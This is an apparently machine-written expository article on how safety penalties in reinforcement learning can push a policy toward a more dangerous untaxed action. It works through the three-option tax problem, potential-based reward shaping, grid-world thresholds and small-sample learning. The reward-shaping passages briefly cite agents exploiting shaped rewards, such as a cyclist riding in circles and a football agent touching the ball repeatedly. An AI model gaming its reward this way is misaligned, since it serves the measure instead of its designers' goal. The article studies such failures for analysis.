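# How penalties on risky actions change the choices of learned AI policies

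## Penalties, risky actions and how a policy learns

A penalty on a risky action is an amount that designers subtract from a learning agent's reward when the agent takes that action. Designers use penalties to make a robot controller or a language model trained by trial and error take the action less often, and this usually works. But the agent has to do something else instead. If a more dangerous action carries no penalty, the agent may switch to that one, and a larger penalty can then lead to more accidents than a smaller one.

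The same difficulty arises when the learner is a person. In *Reliance on small samples and the value of taxing reckless behaviors*, Yakobi, Cohen and colleagues (2020) give the example of the seat-belt chime, an unpleasant noise that taxes driving unbelted. They expect new technology to call for more such taxes. For example, if self-driving cars reliably stop for pedestrians, people could learn to cross the road illegally, and the designers of the traffic system should penalize that. They also cite the concern that banning all phone use at the wheel could shift drivers to other risky behaviour.

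The researchers reduced the question to a choice among three options, simple enough to work through by hand, and designed it for experiments on people. No published experiment appears to have tested a trained AI policy on this choice, so we have to infer its implications for AI from calculations and from results in other kinds of training.

### Learning from sampled outcomes

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent uses rewards to learn how to act. A policy is the rule, learned or fixed, by which an agent chooses its actions. After an action, the agent receives a reward, a number its designers define so that higher is better. In the survey *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2024) states the goal as finding the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards. An expected value is the average of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, so a ticket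 that pays 10 half of the time and nothing otherwise has an expected value of 5.

An agent that knew all the probabilities could calculate the expected value of each action and pick the action with the highest value. Reinforcement learning mostly deals with agents that do not know these probabilities. Such an agent tries actions and adjusts its policy based on the rewards it observes.

The simplest task of this kind is the multi-armed bandit, named after slot machines. A player faces several machines with unknown payout rates and has to find the best one by playing them. The situation is the same in every round, and no choice affects what the machines pay later. In the usual version, the player sees only what the chosen machine paid, which is called partial feedback. Under full feedback, the player also sees what the other machines would have paid.

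A policy in a current AI system is usually a neural network with many adjustable numbers, and training methods differ in how they use rewards to change those numbers. These methods still depend on sampled outcomes, which are a poor guide to an option whose main drawback is a rare, large loss.

### The three-option problem

Yakobi and colleagues devised a problem in which an agent chooses between Safe, Low-Risk and High-Risk in every round. Safe gives 1.35 points for certain. Low-Risk gives 2 points minus a tax, but with probability .03 it causes an accident, a loss of 20 points. High-Risk gives 1.5 points and causes the same accident with probability .06. The tax applies only to Low-Risk and is 0, 0.4 or 0.8 points.

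For a tax of t, the expected value of Low-Risk is

0.97 × (2 − t) − 0.03 × 20 = 1.34 − 0.97t,

and that of High-Risk is 0.94 × 1.5 − 0.06 × 20 = 0.21, whatever the tax.

| Option | Payoff without an accident | Probability of losing 20 | Expected value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe | 1.35 | 0 | 1.35 |
| Low-Risk, tax 0 | 2 | .03 | 1.34 |
| Low-Risk, tax 0.4 | 1.6 | .03 | 0.952 |
| Low-Risk, tax 0.8 | 1.2 | .03 | 0.564 |
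| High-Risk | 1.5 | .06 | 0.21 |

High-Risk has the lowest expected value at every tax level, so an agent that knew the expected values and wanted the largest would never choose it. Without a tax, Safe leads Low-Risk by only a hundredth of a point. The same agent would therefore already choose Safe, and taxing Low-Risk would not change its choice.

Yakobi and colleagues also used two other versions of Safe. One pays 3 points with probability .45 and otherwise nothing. Its expected value is still 1.35 and it still carries no risk of an accident, but the payoff varies from round to round. The other version pays only 0.6 for certain. Low-Risk then becomes the most profitable choice at the moderate tax of 0.4, with an expected value of 0.952. The heavy tax of 0.8 is needed to bring Low-Risk below Safe, and it does so only narrowly, to 0.564.

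The risky options rank differently in the second column of the table, which shows the frequent payoff, meaning an option's payoff when no accident occurs. Without a tax, Low-Risk's frequent payoff is 2 and High-Risk's is 1.5. Low-Risk is still slightly ahead at a tax of 0.4, but at 0.8 its frequent payoff falls to 1.2, below High-Risk's.

The accidents of the two risky options also overlap. In any round in which Low-Risk causes an accident, High-Risk would have caused one too, and High-Risk has further accidents of its own in another 3 rounds out of 100 on average. It follows that without a tax High-Risk never pays more than Low-Risk in any single round. Under a tax of 0.8 it pays 0.3 points more in 94 rounds out of 100. In 3 rounds both options lose 20, and in the remaining 3 High-Risk does worse by 21.2 points. Those last 3 rounds outweigh the 94:

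0.94 × 0.3 − 0.03 × 21.2 = −0.354,

which is the gap between 0.21 and 0.564. An agent that judges by a handful of past rounds will often have none of the decisive ones among them.

In *Myopia drives reckless behavior in response to over-taxation*, Spektor and Wulff (2021) reanalysed the experiments. They describe the task as a variation on the bandit problem with full feedback, in which participants saw all three payoffs after each round but earned only the one they had chosen. More generally, they warn that an intervention can backfire when the tax on one reckless behaviour is too high and other, less attractive reckless actions remain untaxed.

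### A tax on an action and a penalty on an outcome

The charge on Low-Risk is a tax on an action, because it applies when the agent chooses Low-Risk, even in the 97 rounds out of 100 in which nothing goes wrong. (Strictly, Yakobi and colleagues deduct it only in those rounds, and an accident brings a flat loss of 20. With a tax of 0.8, deducting it in every round would make the expected value 0.54 instead of 0.564, which changes nothing of substance.) A penalty on an outcome applies only when the bad outcome occurs, whichever action led to it.

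*Forward-Invariant Policy Classes for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Multicopter Control* (2026) trains an agent to fly a quadcopter by switching between controllers. To keep the flight smooth, the reward penalizes control effort and applies a fixed penalty for every switch. It contains no safety penalty because the agent can choose only among controllers already certified as safe. Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, also enforce safety with a hard constraint. A layer at the end of their policy network replaces any control input that fails the safety conditions with the nearest one that meets them.

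Murphy's notation shows exactly how a tax on an action relates to a penalty for an accident. A reward written R(s, a) depends on the situation s and the action a, while R(s, a, s′) also depends on the next situation, s′. Averaging R(s, a, s′) over the possible next situations, weighted by their probabilities, gives R(s, a). So for an agent that knows the probabilities, an extra loss of d points per accident is equivalent to a tax of 0.03d on Low-Risk and 0.06d on High-Risk. An agent that learns from samples experiences the two very differently, because it incurs the tax nearly every time it takes the action but the accident penalty only rarely.

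With d = 26, the expected value of Low-Risk drops to 0.56, about the same as under the tax of 0.8, and that of High-Risk drops to −1.35. The penalty on accidents widens the gap between the two risky options from 1.13 points to 1.91, whereas the tax narrowed it to 0.354. But the frequent payoffs are still 2 and 1.5, both above Safe at 1.35, so an agent that has not yet seen an accident has no reason to avoid either risky option.

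*Corrective Taxation versus Liability* (Shavell, 2010) compares the same two instruments in economics. One is a tax on an activity, such as a charge on the amount of oil a tanker carries. The other is liability, under which the owner pays for a spill if one happens. The tax requires an estimate of the expected harm, and it gives the wrong incentive where the harm depends on things the tax leaves out, such as the strength of the hull. Liability requires only a measurement of harm that has already occurred, but some of those responsible are never sued, so on average they pay for less harm than they cause. A training signal that misses some accidents would have the same flaw. But the ship owners in Shavell's model know their own risks and weigh them correctly, so his preference for liability does not carry over directly to an agent that has to discover a 3% risk by trial and error.

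Both instruments are forms of reward shaping, which means adding terms to the reward to steer learning. Murphy warns that shaping can change which policy is best. For example, a football-playing agent that earns extra reward for touching the ball may learn to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win. Terms of the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ assigns a number to each situation and γ is the weight on future rewards, avoid this problem because they shift the total reward only by a constant. A tax on Low-Risk cannot take this form, because the situation in a bandit never changes and such a term would be the same for all three options. A tax on one action therefore changes the relative value of the options, as intended, and the designer has to consider which other options gain.

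The effect of raising a penalty depends heavily on how many actions it covers. *Cognitive Policy-Driven LLM for Diagnosis and Intervention of Cognitive Distortions* (2026) describes a language model for emotional-support conversations. In high-risk situations, its reward is positive for any response strategy on a list of safe ones and minus P for every other strategy. Raising P therefore widens the gap between the safe strategies and the rest. Under the paper's assumptions, the probability of a safe choice approaches 1 as P grows without limit. The paper offers this as motivation, not a guarantee, because real penalties are finite and the agent sometimes acts at random during training. Since every unsafe strategy receives the same penalty, raising P doesn't make any of them more attractive relative to another. In the three-option problem, High-Risk is exempt from the tax, so each increase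 makes it more attractive relative to Low-Risk.

### Three measures, and what counts as backfiring

Whether a tax has made an agent safer depends on what one counts. One can count how often the agent chooses Low-Risk, the taxed action. One can count how often it chooses either risky option, which Yakobi and colleagues call the risk rate. Or one can work out the accident rate, which in this problem is

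0.03 × (share of Low-Risk) + 0.06 × (share of High-Risk).

The use of a taxed action, the total share of risky choices and the accident rate can move in different directions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent chooses Safe 30 times in 100 and Low-Risk 70 times. After the tax on Low-Risk increases, it chooses Safe 50 times, Low-Risk 10 times and High-Risk 40 times. The share of risky choices has dropped from 70% to 50%, but the accident rate has risen from 2.1% to 2.7%. Someone who monitored only the use of Low-Risk, or only the share of risky choices, would report an improvement.

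High-Risk is exactly twice as dangerous as Low-Risk, so the accident rate stays the same if half of the choices that leave Low-Risk go to High-Risk and the other half go to Safe. If more than half go to High-Risk, the accident rate rises. The total number of risky choices rises only if High-Risk gains more than Low-Risk loses, which makes Safe rarer. So when the penalized action has become rarer, a rise in that total means more accidents, but accidents can also increase without such a rise. If the alternative were ten times as dangerous as the penalized action, the benefit would disappear if one in ten of the choices that left the penalized action went to the alternative.

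Yakobi and colleagues use this formula to calculate the accident rate from the choices instead of counting the accidents that occurred. This method is better for events this rare, because even someone who chose Low-Risk in every one of 100 rounds would have about a 5% chance of seeing no accident. The rate is also an adequate measure of harm here because every accident deducts the same 20 points. Where accidents differ in severity, a designer would have to weight them.

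A tax backfires when raising it raises the accident rate, so whether it has backfired depends on which lower tax it is compared with. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the accident rate is 2.0% with no tax, 1.2% at a tax of 0.4 and 1.7% at a tax of 0.8. The heavy tax has backfired compared with the moderate one but is still better than no tax, so it would be sensible to lower the tax but keep it. If the rate at 0.8 were 2.4%, the heavy tax would have backfired compared with both, and a designer who could choose only between the heavy tax and no tax would do better with no tax.

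Yakobi and colleagues predicted both kinds of backfiring in advance for the version of the problem in which Safe pays 3 or nothing. For the versions in which Safe pays a guaranteed amount, they tested only taxes of 0.4 and 0.8, so the results can show whether the higher tax did harm compared with the lower one, but not whether people would have been safer with no tax.

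## When a penalty shifts a perfectly informed agent to a worse action

A penalty can lead an agent to a worse action even when the agent knows every probability and makes no mistakes. Yakobi and colleagues describe this as the standard economic account of over-taxation and credit it to Allingham and Sandmo's 1972 article on tax evasion. A high tax does harm when it lowers the expected utility of the taxed behaviour below that of a more dangerous alternative. Utility is how much an outcome is worth to the person choosing, and reward plays that role for a learning agent. An agent that then switches is responding correctly to the payoffs its designers set, so more data or longer training would not help.

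The argument rests on four premises:

1. The agent chooses the action with the highest expected reward, after penalties.
2. The penalty covers some dangerous actions but leaves a more dangerous one uncovered.
3. The penalty takes the expected reward of the covered action from above that of the uncovered one to below it.
4. No safe action has a higher expected reward than both.

If all four hold, the agent ends up taking the more dangerous action.

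### Testing the premises on the three options

The tax in the three-option problem covers Low-Risk and exempts High-Risk, so the second premise holds by construction. The first premise, that the agent is perfectly informed, is a stronger idealisation than it may seem, because even an agent that uses all its data isn't perfectly informed. Yakobi and colleagues simulated agents that always chose the option with the highest average payoff over all previous rounds. With a guaranteed payoff of 1.35 from Safe and a tax of 0.8, these agents chose High-Risk in 50% of the first 25 rounds and in 4% of the remaining 75. They needed to see enough accidents before their averages came close to the expected values, which a perfectly informed agent knows from the first round.

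For such an agent, Low-Risk is worth 1.34 − 0.97t at a tax of t, and High-Risk is always worth 0.21. The two are equal when

t = (1.34 − 0.21) / 0.97 ≈ 1.165.

(If the agent also paid the tax in rounds with an accident, the crossing would come at 1.13.) The experiments used taxes of 0.4 and 0.8, both well below the crossing, so the third premise fails at both. A dislike of large losses would raise the crossing further, since High-Risk causes twice as many of them. An agent that considered only the frequent payoffs, however, would switch at a tax of 0.5. If people move to High-Risk at a tax of 0.8, the economic account can't explain it unless they like the risk.

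The fourth premise fails at every tax, because Safe is worth 1.35. Even at a tax of 1.2, where Low-Risk has fallen to 0.176 and High-Risk is the better of the two risky options, the agent chooses Safe. To get the backfire we have to make Safe worse or remove it:

| Expected value of Safe | Choice as the tax rises | Accident rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.35 | Safe throughout | 0 throughout |
| 0.6 | Low-Risk, then Safe above a tax of 0.763 | falls from 3% to 0 |
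| 0.1, or no Safe option | Low-Risk, then High-Risk above a tax of 1.165 | rises from 3% to 6% |

A large enough tax on Low-Risk eliminates accidents if Safe is worth even slightly more than High-Risk, which is worth 0.21. If Safe is worth slightly less, the same tax doubles accidents. Designers could easily cause this by oversight. Suppose they reward only completed work, so the only safe option is to do nothing and earn 0. High-Risk is then better than the safe option, so a heavy tax on Low-Risk makes the agent choose High-Risk.

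The size of the tax determines only whether the agent leaves Low-Risk. If it leaves, it switches to the untaxed option that is worth most. A perfectly informed agent facing one fixed choice therefore changes its behaviour at most once as the tax rises, so its accident rate may fall or rise but can't fall first and then rise.

A policy applied across many different situations can show that U-shape, though. Suppose Safe is worth 0.6 in half the situations and is unavailable in the other half. Without a tax, the agent chooses Low-Risk everywhere and the accident rate is 3%. At a tax of 0.8, it switches to Safe wherever it can, and the rate halves to 1.5%. At 1.2, it also switches from Low-Risk to High-Risk in the situations without a Safe option, and the rate returns to 3%. If Safe were unavailable in more than half the situations, the heavy tax would cause more accidents than no tax.

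This makes U-shapes outside the laboratory hard to interpret. Yakobi and colleagues cite a study of medical units by Katz-Navon, Naveh and Stern (2005), in which reported errors were lowest at an intermediate level of self-reported standardisation. That pattern could reflect staff who misjudge rare risks or, equally, well-informed staff who sometimes have no good way to comply. The experiments avoid this ambiguity by fixing the payoffs and keeping the tax below 1.165.

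### When every step has a cost

In the three-option problem, the tax does not apply to Safe. In a task that takes several steps, a penalty can also apply to the safe course of action, and the total penalty is larger if that course takes longer.

*Making Complex Decisions*, a chapter of Russell and Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence, describes an agent on a grid four squares wide and three high. The agent starts in the bottom left corner. The top right corner is an exit worth +1, and the square directly below it is an exit worth −1. The second square of the middle row is blocked. A move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and slips to each side with probability 0.1, and an agent that hits a wall stays where it is. Each move has a reward of −0.04, which gives the agent a reason to finish quickly.

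The agent can reach the good exit in five moves, either by going up the left side and along the top or by going along the bottom and up the third column, right beside the bad exit. It can reach the bad exit in four. Each move reduces the reward by c. If the agent never slipped, it would earn 1 − 5c by heading for the good exit and −1 − 4c by heading for the bad one, so the bad exit would be the better choice once c exceeded 2.

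Slipping makes that point come at a lower cost and adds intermediate stages. At a cost of 0.04, the best policy is cautious: an agent in the third square of the bottom row could reach the good exit in three moves, but it goes back and takes the long way round, which needs at least seven. *MDP*, Hahsler's worked implementation of the example in code, gives the detour a value of 0.651, only slightly above the shortcut's 0.633. Solving the equations for other costs shows that the shortcut becomes better at a cost of 0.045.

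An exercise for *Making Complex Decisions* is to find all such thresholds, with the hint that the value of any fixed policy is a straight line when plotted against the cost per move. That value is the chance of reaching the good exit, minus the chance of reaching the bad one, minus the cost per move times the average number of moves. The best policy changes where its line crosses another policy's line.

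For an agent at the start, the first large increase in risk comes when it abandons the left side for the route along the bottom. Just before this switch, it needs 6.33 moves on average and has a 3.6% chance of ending in the bad exit. Just after it, the agent needs only 5.91 moves, but the chance of a bad ending is 18.9%. The change loses 2 × (0.189 − 0.036) ≈ 0.307 points at the exits and saves 0.42 moves, so it pays as soon as a move costs more than about 0.73. The same method gives the full picture for an agent that starts in the bottom left corner:

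| Cost per move | Chance of ending in the bad exit |
| --- | --- |
| below 0.027 | 0 |
| 0.027 to 0.085 | 1.4% |
| 0.085 to 0.453 | 2.7% |
| 0.453 to 0.731 | 3.6% |
| 0.731 to 1.564 | 18.9% |
| 1.564 to 1.650 | 79% |
| above 1.650 | 89% |

Whenever raising the penalty changes these odds, it makes them worse, even though the agent knows the grid perfectly and the good exit is always worth 2 points more than the bad one. The penalty itself has made the fourth premise true. When the penalty is low, a safe plan is better than the dangerous ones, but it takes longer, so each increase in the penalty lowers its value more than theirs.

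Russell and Norvig describe only some of these ranges. According to their text, the agent takes no risks at all below a cost of 0.0221, takes the shortest route to the good exit between 0.0850 and 0.4278, and heads for the nearest exit, good or bad, above 1.6284. The equations confirm 0.0221 and 0.0850, but the other two boundaries should be 0.4526 and 1.6497. (They also give ten best policies in all, which agrees with the textbook's count.)

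The boundary at 0.4526, which is the easier of the two to derive, concerns the bottom right corner, directly below the bad exit. Let U be the value of being in the square to the left of the corner. If the agent goes up, it enters the bad exit with probability 0.8 and slips to the left with probability 0.1. If it goes left, these two probabilities swap. In both cases it stays put with probability 0.1. Going left is therefore better by 0.7 × (U + 1), so the agent deliberately heads for the bad exit once U falls below −1. U reaches −1 when the penalty is 0.4526.

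The error at the upper boundary is small, but it affects what the agent should do. Gao (2021), in *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1*, uses the printed figure of 1.6284. Her diagram for costs above 1.6284 shows the agent in the square to the left of the bad exit still heading for the good exit, which she explains is better on average. That is correct only for costs up to 1.6497. Above that, the agent should step into the bad exit from that square too.

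### Rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

Some additions to the reward can never cause this kind of switch. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified which ones. Their theorem concerns the shaping terms described earlier, which *Inverse RL*, a set of lecture notes, writes as

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

Φ assigns each situation a number called its potential. Whatever potentials the designer chooses, the policies that were best before the addition are still best afterwards.

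The reason is that the terms cancel along any path. Over a sequence of situations s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, they add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀).

Each potential after the first is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels, and what remains depends only on where the agent started. This holds if γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, or, when γ equals 1 as in the grid, if the task ends and all exits have the same potential. Every plan from a given situation then gains or loses the same amount, so their ranking stays the same.

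Suppose a designer wants to keep the agent out of the square to the left of the bad exit, and gives that square a potential of −0.5 and all others 0. The agent then loses 0.5 when it enters the square and gets 0.5 back when it leaves, even if it leaves through the bad exit, so a perfectly informed agent ignores the penalty. The same cancellation prevents a familiar failure of reward shaping, in which a simulated cyclist rewarded for progress towards its goal learned to ride in circles. With a potential, the agent loses on the second half of the circle what it gained on the first, so it gains nothing by circling. Ng and colleagues traced several well-known failures of this sort to terms that were not based on a potential.

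The theorem also shows why the penalty per move matters so much in the grid. In a task that never ends, with γ below 1, a flat penalty of c per step is potential-based, because setting Φ to c/(1 − γ) in every situation gives γΦ − Φ = −c. It lowers the value of every policy equally, so it doesn't change which policy is best. In the grid, the penalties stop when the agent exits, so an early exit becomes more attractive as the penalty per move rises.

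The tax on Low-Risk can't take the potential-based form, and taxes on actions generally can't. A potential-based term adds the same amount to two actions that lead to the same next situation, so it can't penalize only one of them. When the actions lead to different situations, a tax could fit the form only if the agent recovered it later.

*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also shows that, conversely, any other added term may change the best policy unless one assumes more about the task. Every such term does damage in some task, but it can be harmless in others. The tax on Low-Risk, for example, never changes the best choice as long as Safe is worth 1.35. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the 1999 result by characterising all the changes to the reward that preserve the best policies.

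Designers who use shaping as a training aid want this invariance because the original reward is still the true goal and the extra terms only guide the search. Klassen's 2016 slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describe the procedure as learning a policy on a problem with a modified reward and then using it on the original problem. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* covers several methods that learn a Q-value for each action, which is an estimate of the total reward that follows from taking it. It shows that adding the potential to an agent's initial Q-values leads to the same updates throughout learning as giving it the shaping rewards. A potential can therefore help the agent find the best policy sooner without changing which policy is best.

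A safety penalty is meant to change which policy is best, because the best policy under the original reward is too dangerous. Designers therefore have to give up the theorem's guarantee and find another way to check which action becomes best once the penalty applies. For a perfectly informed agent choosing once, the designer only has to find the highest-value action that the penalty doesn't cover and check whether it is safe. In a task with several steps, the designer has to compare whole plans, including any penalties that the safe plan incurs along the way. One alternative is constrained training, which sets a limit on harm instead of penalizing it.

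## Choosing from a small sample of past outcomes

A perfectly informed agent never chooses High-Risk at the taxes in the experiments. An agent that judges the options by a handful of past rounds often does, because those rounds usually contain no accident. If an event has probability p in each round, the chance that it doesn't occur in any of k randomly drawn rounds is (1 − p)^k. With ten rounds, the chance of seeing no accident is 74% for Low-Risk, where accidents have a probability of .03, and 54% for High-Risk, where the probability is .06. The formula applies to any small batch of outcomes, including the groups of attempts that some methods of training AI policies compare in a single update.

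In *On the description-experience gap, and human reaction to dynamic systems*, Erev uses the formula to calculate that most samples miss an event when k is below log(0.5)/log(1 − p). That means 13 draws or fewer for an event with a probability of .05, 11 or fewer for High-Risk's accident, and 22 or fewer for Low-Risk's.

Averaged over many agents, the share of accidents in such samples equals the true probability, but the accidents are spread very unevenly. With five draws, 73% of agents see no High-Risk accident, and the rest see one in at least a fifth of their draws, which is far above the true rate. These errors don't cancel out in the agents' choices. Agents that overestimate the risk avoid High-Risk, but they would also avoid it if they knew the true probability. Only the agents that saw no accident choose differently because of their error.

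### Described and experienced risks

People treat a rare event differently depending on how they learned about it. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues gave 100 students choices between two options. Half of the students read a description of the payoffs and probabilities. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons and could click each as often as they liked to see what it paid before making one choice for real money.

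One choice was between losing 3 points for certain and a 10% chance of losing 32. The gamble is slightly worse on average, with an expected value of −3.2. Only 36% of those who read the description took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who learned about the options by clicking. The outcomes each person saw while clicking explain much of this difference. Of the 25 people who clicked, 12 saw the large loss less often than its probability implied, and all 12 took the gamble. Only 6 of the other 13 did.

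Psychologists call this pattern underweighting of rare events, which means choosing as if a rare outcome were less likely than it is. People who read a description tend to do the opposite. Underweighting can lead to better choices. An 80% chance of 4 points has a higher expected value than 3 points for certain, and 88% of the clickers chose it, compared with 36% of the readers. Underweighting can also make people too cautious. A 10% chance of 32 points is worth slightly more than the sure 3, but only 20% of the clickers chose it, compared with 48% of the readers.

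The clickers typically drew only about 15 times across both buttons, and 78% of them saw the rare event less often than expected. Larger samples are less likely to miss the event, but seeing it too rarely is still somewhat more common than seeing it too often. If 1,000 people each draw 20 times from an option with a 10% chance of the event, about 392 see it fewer than the expected two times and 323 see it more often.

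Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, pooled more than 70,000 choices from studies of this kind. Small samples were the largest cause of the difference between choices made from description and choices made from experience. But some of the difference remained when the samples closely matched the true probabilities, so it must have other causes too.

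People can come to underweight a rare event even after reading its probability. Erev describes an experiment in which participants chose repeatedly between a certain loss of 1 and a 1-in-20 chance of losing 20, with both options fully described. At first they chose each option about equally often. After seeing the outcomes of five rounds, they took the gamble 65% of the time, although the outcomes gave no new information about the odds.

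The students with the buttons had small samples because they stopped looking. Participants in the three-option experiments, however, see all three payoffs after every round, and over 100 rounds High-Risk has about six accidents on average. A small sample can explain their choices only if they act as if they had consulted a few of those rounds and ignored the rest. Yakobi and colleagues draw the same distinction. In studies with free sampling, people choose as if they gave equal weight to everything they saw, whereas in repeated choices they seem to use only part of it.

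### The full-data rule and the naive sampler

An agent that follows the full-data rule always chooses the option with the highest average payoff so far. This is a sensible way to use experience if the payoffs never change.

The naive sampler uses only some of the history. In the version that Yakobi and colleagues simulated, it works as follows:

1. Each agent gets its own sample size k, a whole number between 1 and κ (kappa), with every value equally likely.
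2. In the first round, the agent chooses at random.
3. In each later round, it draws k past rounds at random, with every past round equally likely however old it is. It draws with replacement, so the same round can come up more than once.
4. It works out what each option would have paid on average in the drawn rounds and chooses the option with the highest average.

The model has one adjustable number, κ, which Yakobi and colleagues set to 9, the value that had best fitted earlier experiments with two options. The average agent therefore draws five rounds. Versions of the model differ in how they set k, the number of rounds drawn. Roth, Wänke and Erev (2016), in *Click Or Skip*, let k vary from round to round as well as between people. The "sample-of-5" model in *Impact of experience on the tendency to accept recommended defaults* fixes it at five for everyone.

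*Reminders of past choices bias decisions for reward in humans* models people as choosing by recalling a few individual past rewards, with recent ones more likely to come to mind. If the number of recalled rewards grew without limit, their average would equal a running average that the learner updates after every outcome. When only a few are recalled, their average varies around that running average from one choice to the next.

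The same sampler can be too reckless in one situation and too cautious in another. Roth and colleagues give the example of reading a text message while driving, which gains 1 point nine times out of ten and otherwise loses 10. Ignoring the message gains nothing, so reading it is worse by 0.1 points on average, yet the naive sampler reads it 64% of the time. They also consider checking a contract for hidden charges. Checking loses 1 point and saves 11 in the one case out of ten where there are charges, so it gains points on average, but the sampler checks only 34% of the time.

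The basic model exaggerates how strongly bad gambles attract people when there are more of them. Suppose an agent can take 1 point for certain or choose one of several independent gambles, each with an equal chance of winning or losing 10. If the agent samples five past rounds, any given gamble will average more than 1 point half of the time. With ten such gambles, at least one will do so in 999 cases out of 1,000, so the agent almost always gambles. Roth and colleagues introduced the two-stage sampler because of this problem.

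With three options, the two-stage sampler first compares the two whose past payoffs have varied most. It draws k rounds and provisionally picks whichever option did better. It then draws k new rounds to compare this pick with the third option. It values the pick by its average over all 2k rounds, and the third option by its average over the k new rounds alone. A gamble that looked good by luck in the first sample therefore has to do well in the second too.

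### Why people might consult so few outcomes

People stop drawing early partly because drawing takes time. Hertwig and Pleskac (2010), in *Decisions from experience*, cite a study in which making payoffs ten times as large roughly tripled the number of draws. Limited memory may also lead people to stop. Hertwig and Pleskac add that small samples make options look more different than they are, which makes it easier to choose. Someone who draws seven times from an option with a 10% chance of 32 points may well see seven zeros. The option then looks 3 points worse than a sure 3 points, although it is 0.2 points better on average.

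Small samples are also good enough for many choices. Hertwig and Pleskac used 1,000 pairs of randomly generated gambles to calculate how often the option with the higher sample average is really the better one. With seven draws from each option, it was better 81% of the time, and going from 10 draws to 20 added only 2 percentage points. But their gambles had probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, so few of the choices depended on a rare event.

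These arguments explain why people stop looking, but not why someone who has already seen a hundred rounds would ignore most of them. The simplest explanation is that people rely on the most recent outcomes. Hertwig and colleagues found some support for this in their clicking experiment, where the second half of people's draws predicted 75% of their choices and the first half only 59%.

But the reaction to a rare event doesn't simply fade. Erev and Marx (2023), in *Humans as intuitive classifiers*, describe experiments in which people chose between a safe option and a gamble with a rare, extreme outcome. They were least likely to make the choice that the outcome favoured three rounds after it, and most likely to make it 11 to 16 rounds after it. (According to *Learning in settings with partial feedback and the wavy recency effect*, rare losses produce this wave only under full feedback.)

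Plonsky, Teodorescu and Erev's explanation, in *Reliance on small samples, the wavy recency effect, and similarity-based learning* (2015), is that people look for past situations similar to the present one and choose what worked best in those. Situations can be similar because the same sequence of outcomes came just before them. Erev gives the example of two buttons, one that has paid −1, −1, −1, +2 over and over and one that always pays 0. After 15 rounds, the first button has lost an average of 0.4 points per round, and its last three payoffs were all −1. Most people would press it now, relying on only the three past rounds that also followed three losses in a row.

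This way of choosing produces small samples just after a rare loss. Erev and Marx consider the 64th round of a task in which a gamble yields 1 point nine times out of ten and otherwise loses 10. A person who matches on the last three rounds has about 44 similar rounds to consult if all three were gains, but fewer than five if one was a loss. The gamble's average in those similar rounds is more likely to be positive after a recent loss (about 60%) than after three gains (just under 50%).

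Looking for similar past situations helps when outcomes follow patterns. In the three-option problem, every round is independent of the last, so this search only discards data. If Plonsky and colleagues are right, the naive sampler's random draws stand in for the search, and sample size depends on what has just happened rather than being a fixed trait of the person.

### The three options under small samples

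In the version of the problem where Safe always yields 1.35, we can calculate which option a naive sampler would choose. Low-Risk has the highest frequent payoff at a tax of 0.4, but High-Risk has the highest once the tax exceeds 0.5.

At a tax of 0.8, the agent chooses High-Risk if its sample contains no High-Risk accident, and Safe otherwise, because a single accident lowers High-Risk's average enough to make Safe look better. In a sample of ten rounds, for example, one loss of 20 lowers that average from 1.5 to −0.65. With k draws, the probability of choosing High-Risk is .94^k, which is .73 for 5 draws, .54 for 10 and .29 for 20. An agent with seven draws finds the best option only 35% of the time, compared with 81% for Hertwig and Pleskac's random gambles.

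At a tax of 0.4, the agent chooses Low-Risk if its sample contains no Low-Risk accident, which has probability .97^k. The accident rates are therefore

0.03 × 0.97^k at a tax of 0.4, and

0.06 × 0.94^k at a tax of 0.8.

The higher tax causes more accidents as long as (0.97/0.94)^k is below 2. That is the case up to k = 22, and from k = 23 the higher tax reduces accidents. (The formulas hold for samples of up to 86 rounds. In larger ones, a single accident is no longer enough to put the agent off Low-Risk at a tax of 0.4.)

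This is a derivation from the payoffs, not a published finding. It assumes that every agent has the same fixed k, that the history is long enough to contain accidents at their true rates, and that the agent judges all options on the same drawn rounds. Averaging the two formulas over k from 1 to 9 gives accident rates of 2.6% and 4.5%, which match the rates Yakobi and colleagues report for simulated naive samplers after the first 25 rounds.

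The threshold of 22 depends on all three assumptions:

- If sample sizes vary evenly between 1 and κ, the higher tax does harm until κ reaches about 90, an average of about 45 draws. The agents with the smallest samples have most of the accidents, and the higher tax harms them more than it helps the others.
- A short history makes the agent more likely to miss accidents, because the history may contain too few of them and redrawing the same rounds can't add any. After 20 rounds, an agent that draws ten of them misses High-Risk's accidents 61% of the time, instead of 54% with a long history.
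- If the agent judges each option on different rounds, the higher tax does harm only up to k = 11. At a tax of 0.4, such an agent sometimes sees an accident for Low-Risk but none for High-Risk, and then it chooses High-Risk even at the lower tax.

The two-stage sampler also has a threshold of 11 draws per stage. Here, it chooses a risky option only if neither of its two samples contains an accident for that option, so it behaves like a basic sampler with twice as many draws.

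An agent that follows the full-data rule also has a small sample while its history is short. The formula for High-Risk explains why, in the simulations by Yakobi and colleagues, such agents chose High-Risk in half of the first 25 rounds. During those rounds, their accident rate was 3% at a tax of 0.8 and 2.1% at a tax of 0.4. In the remaining 75 rounds, the rate was lower at the higher tax, 0.3% compared with 0.7%.

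### Taxes between 0.5 and 1.165

High-Risk usually yields more than Low-Risk but is worse on average when the tax is between 0.5, where the two options' frequent payoffs are equal, and 1.165, where their expected values are equal. An agent's preference between them therefore depends on how many past outcomes it samples.

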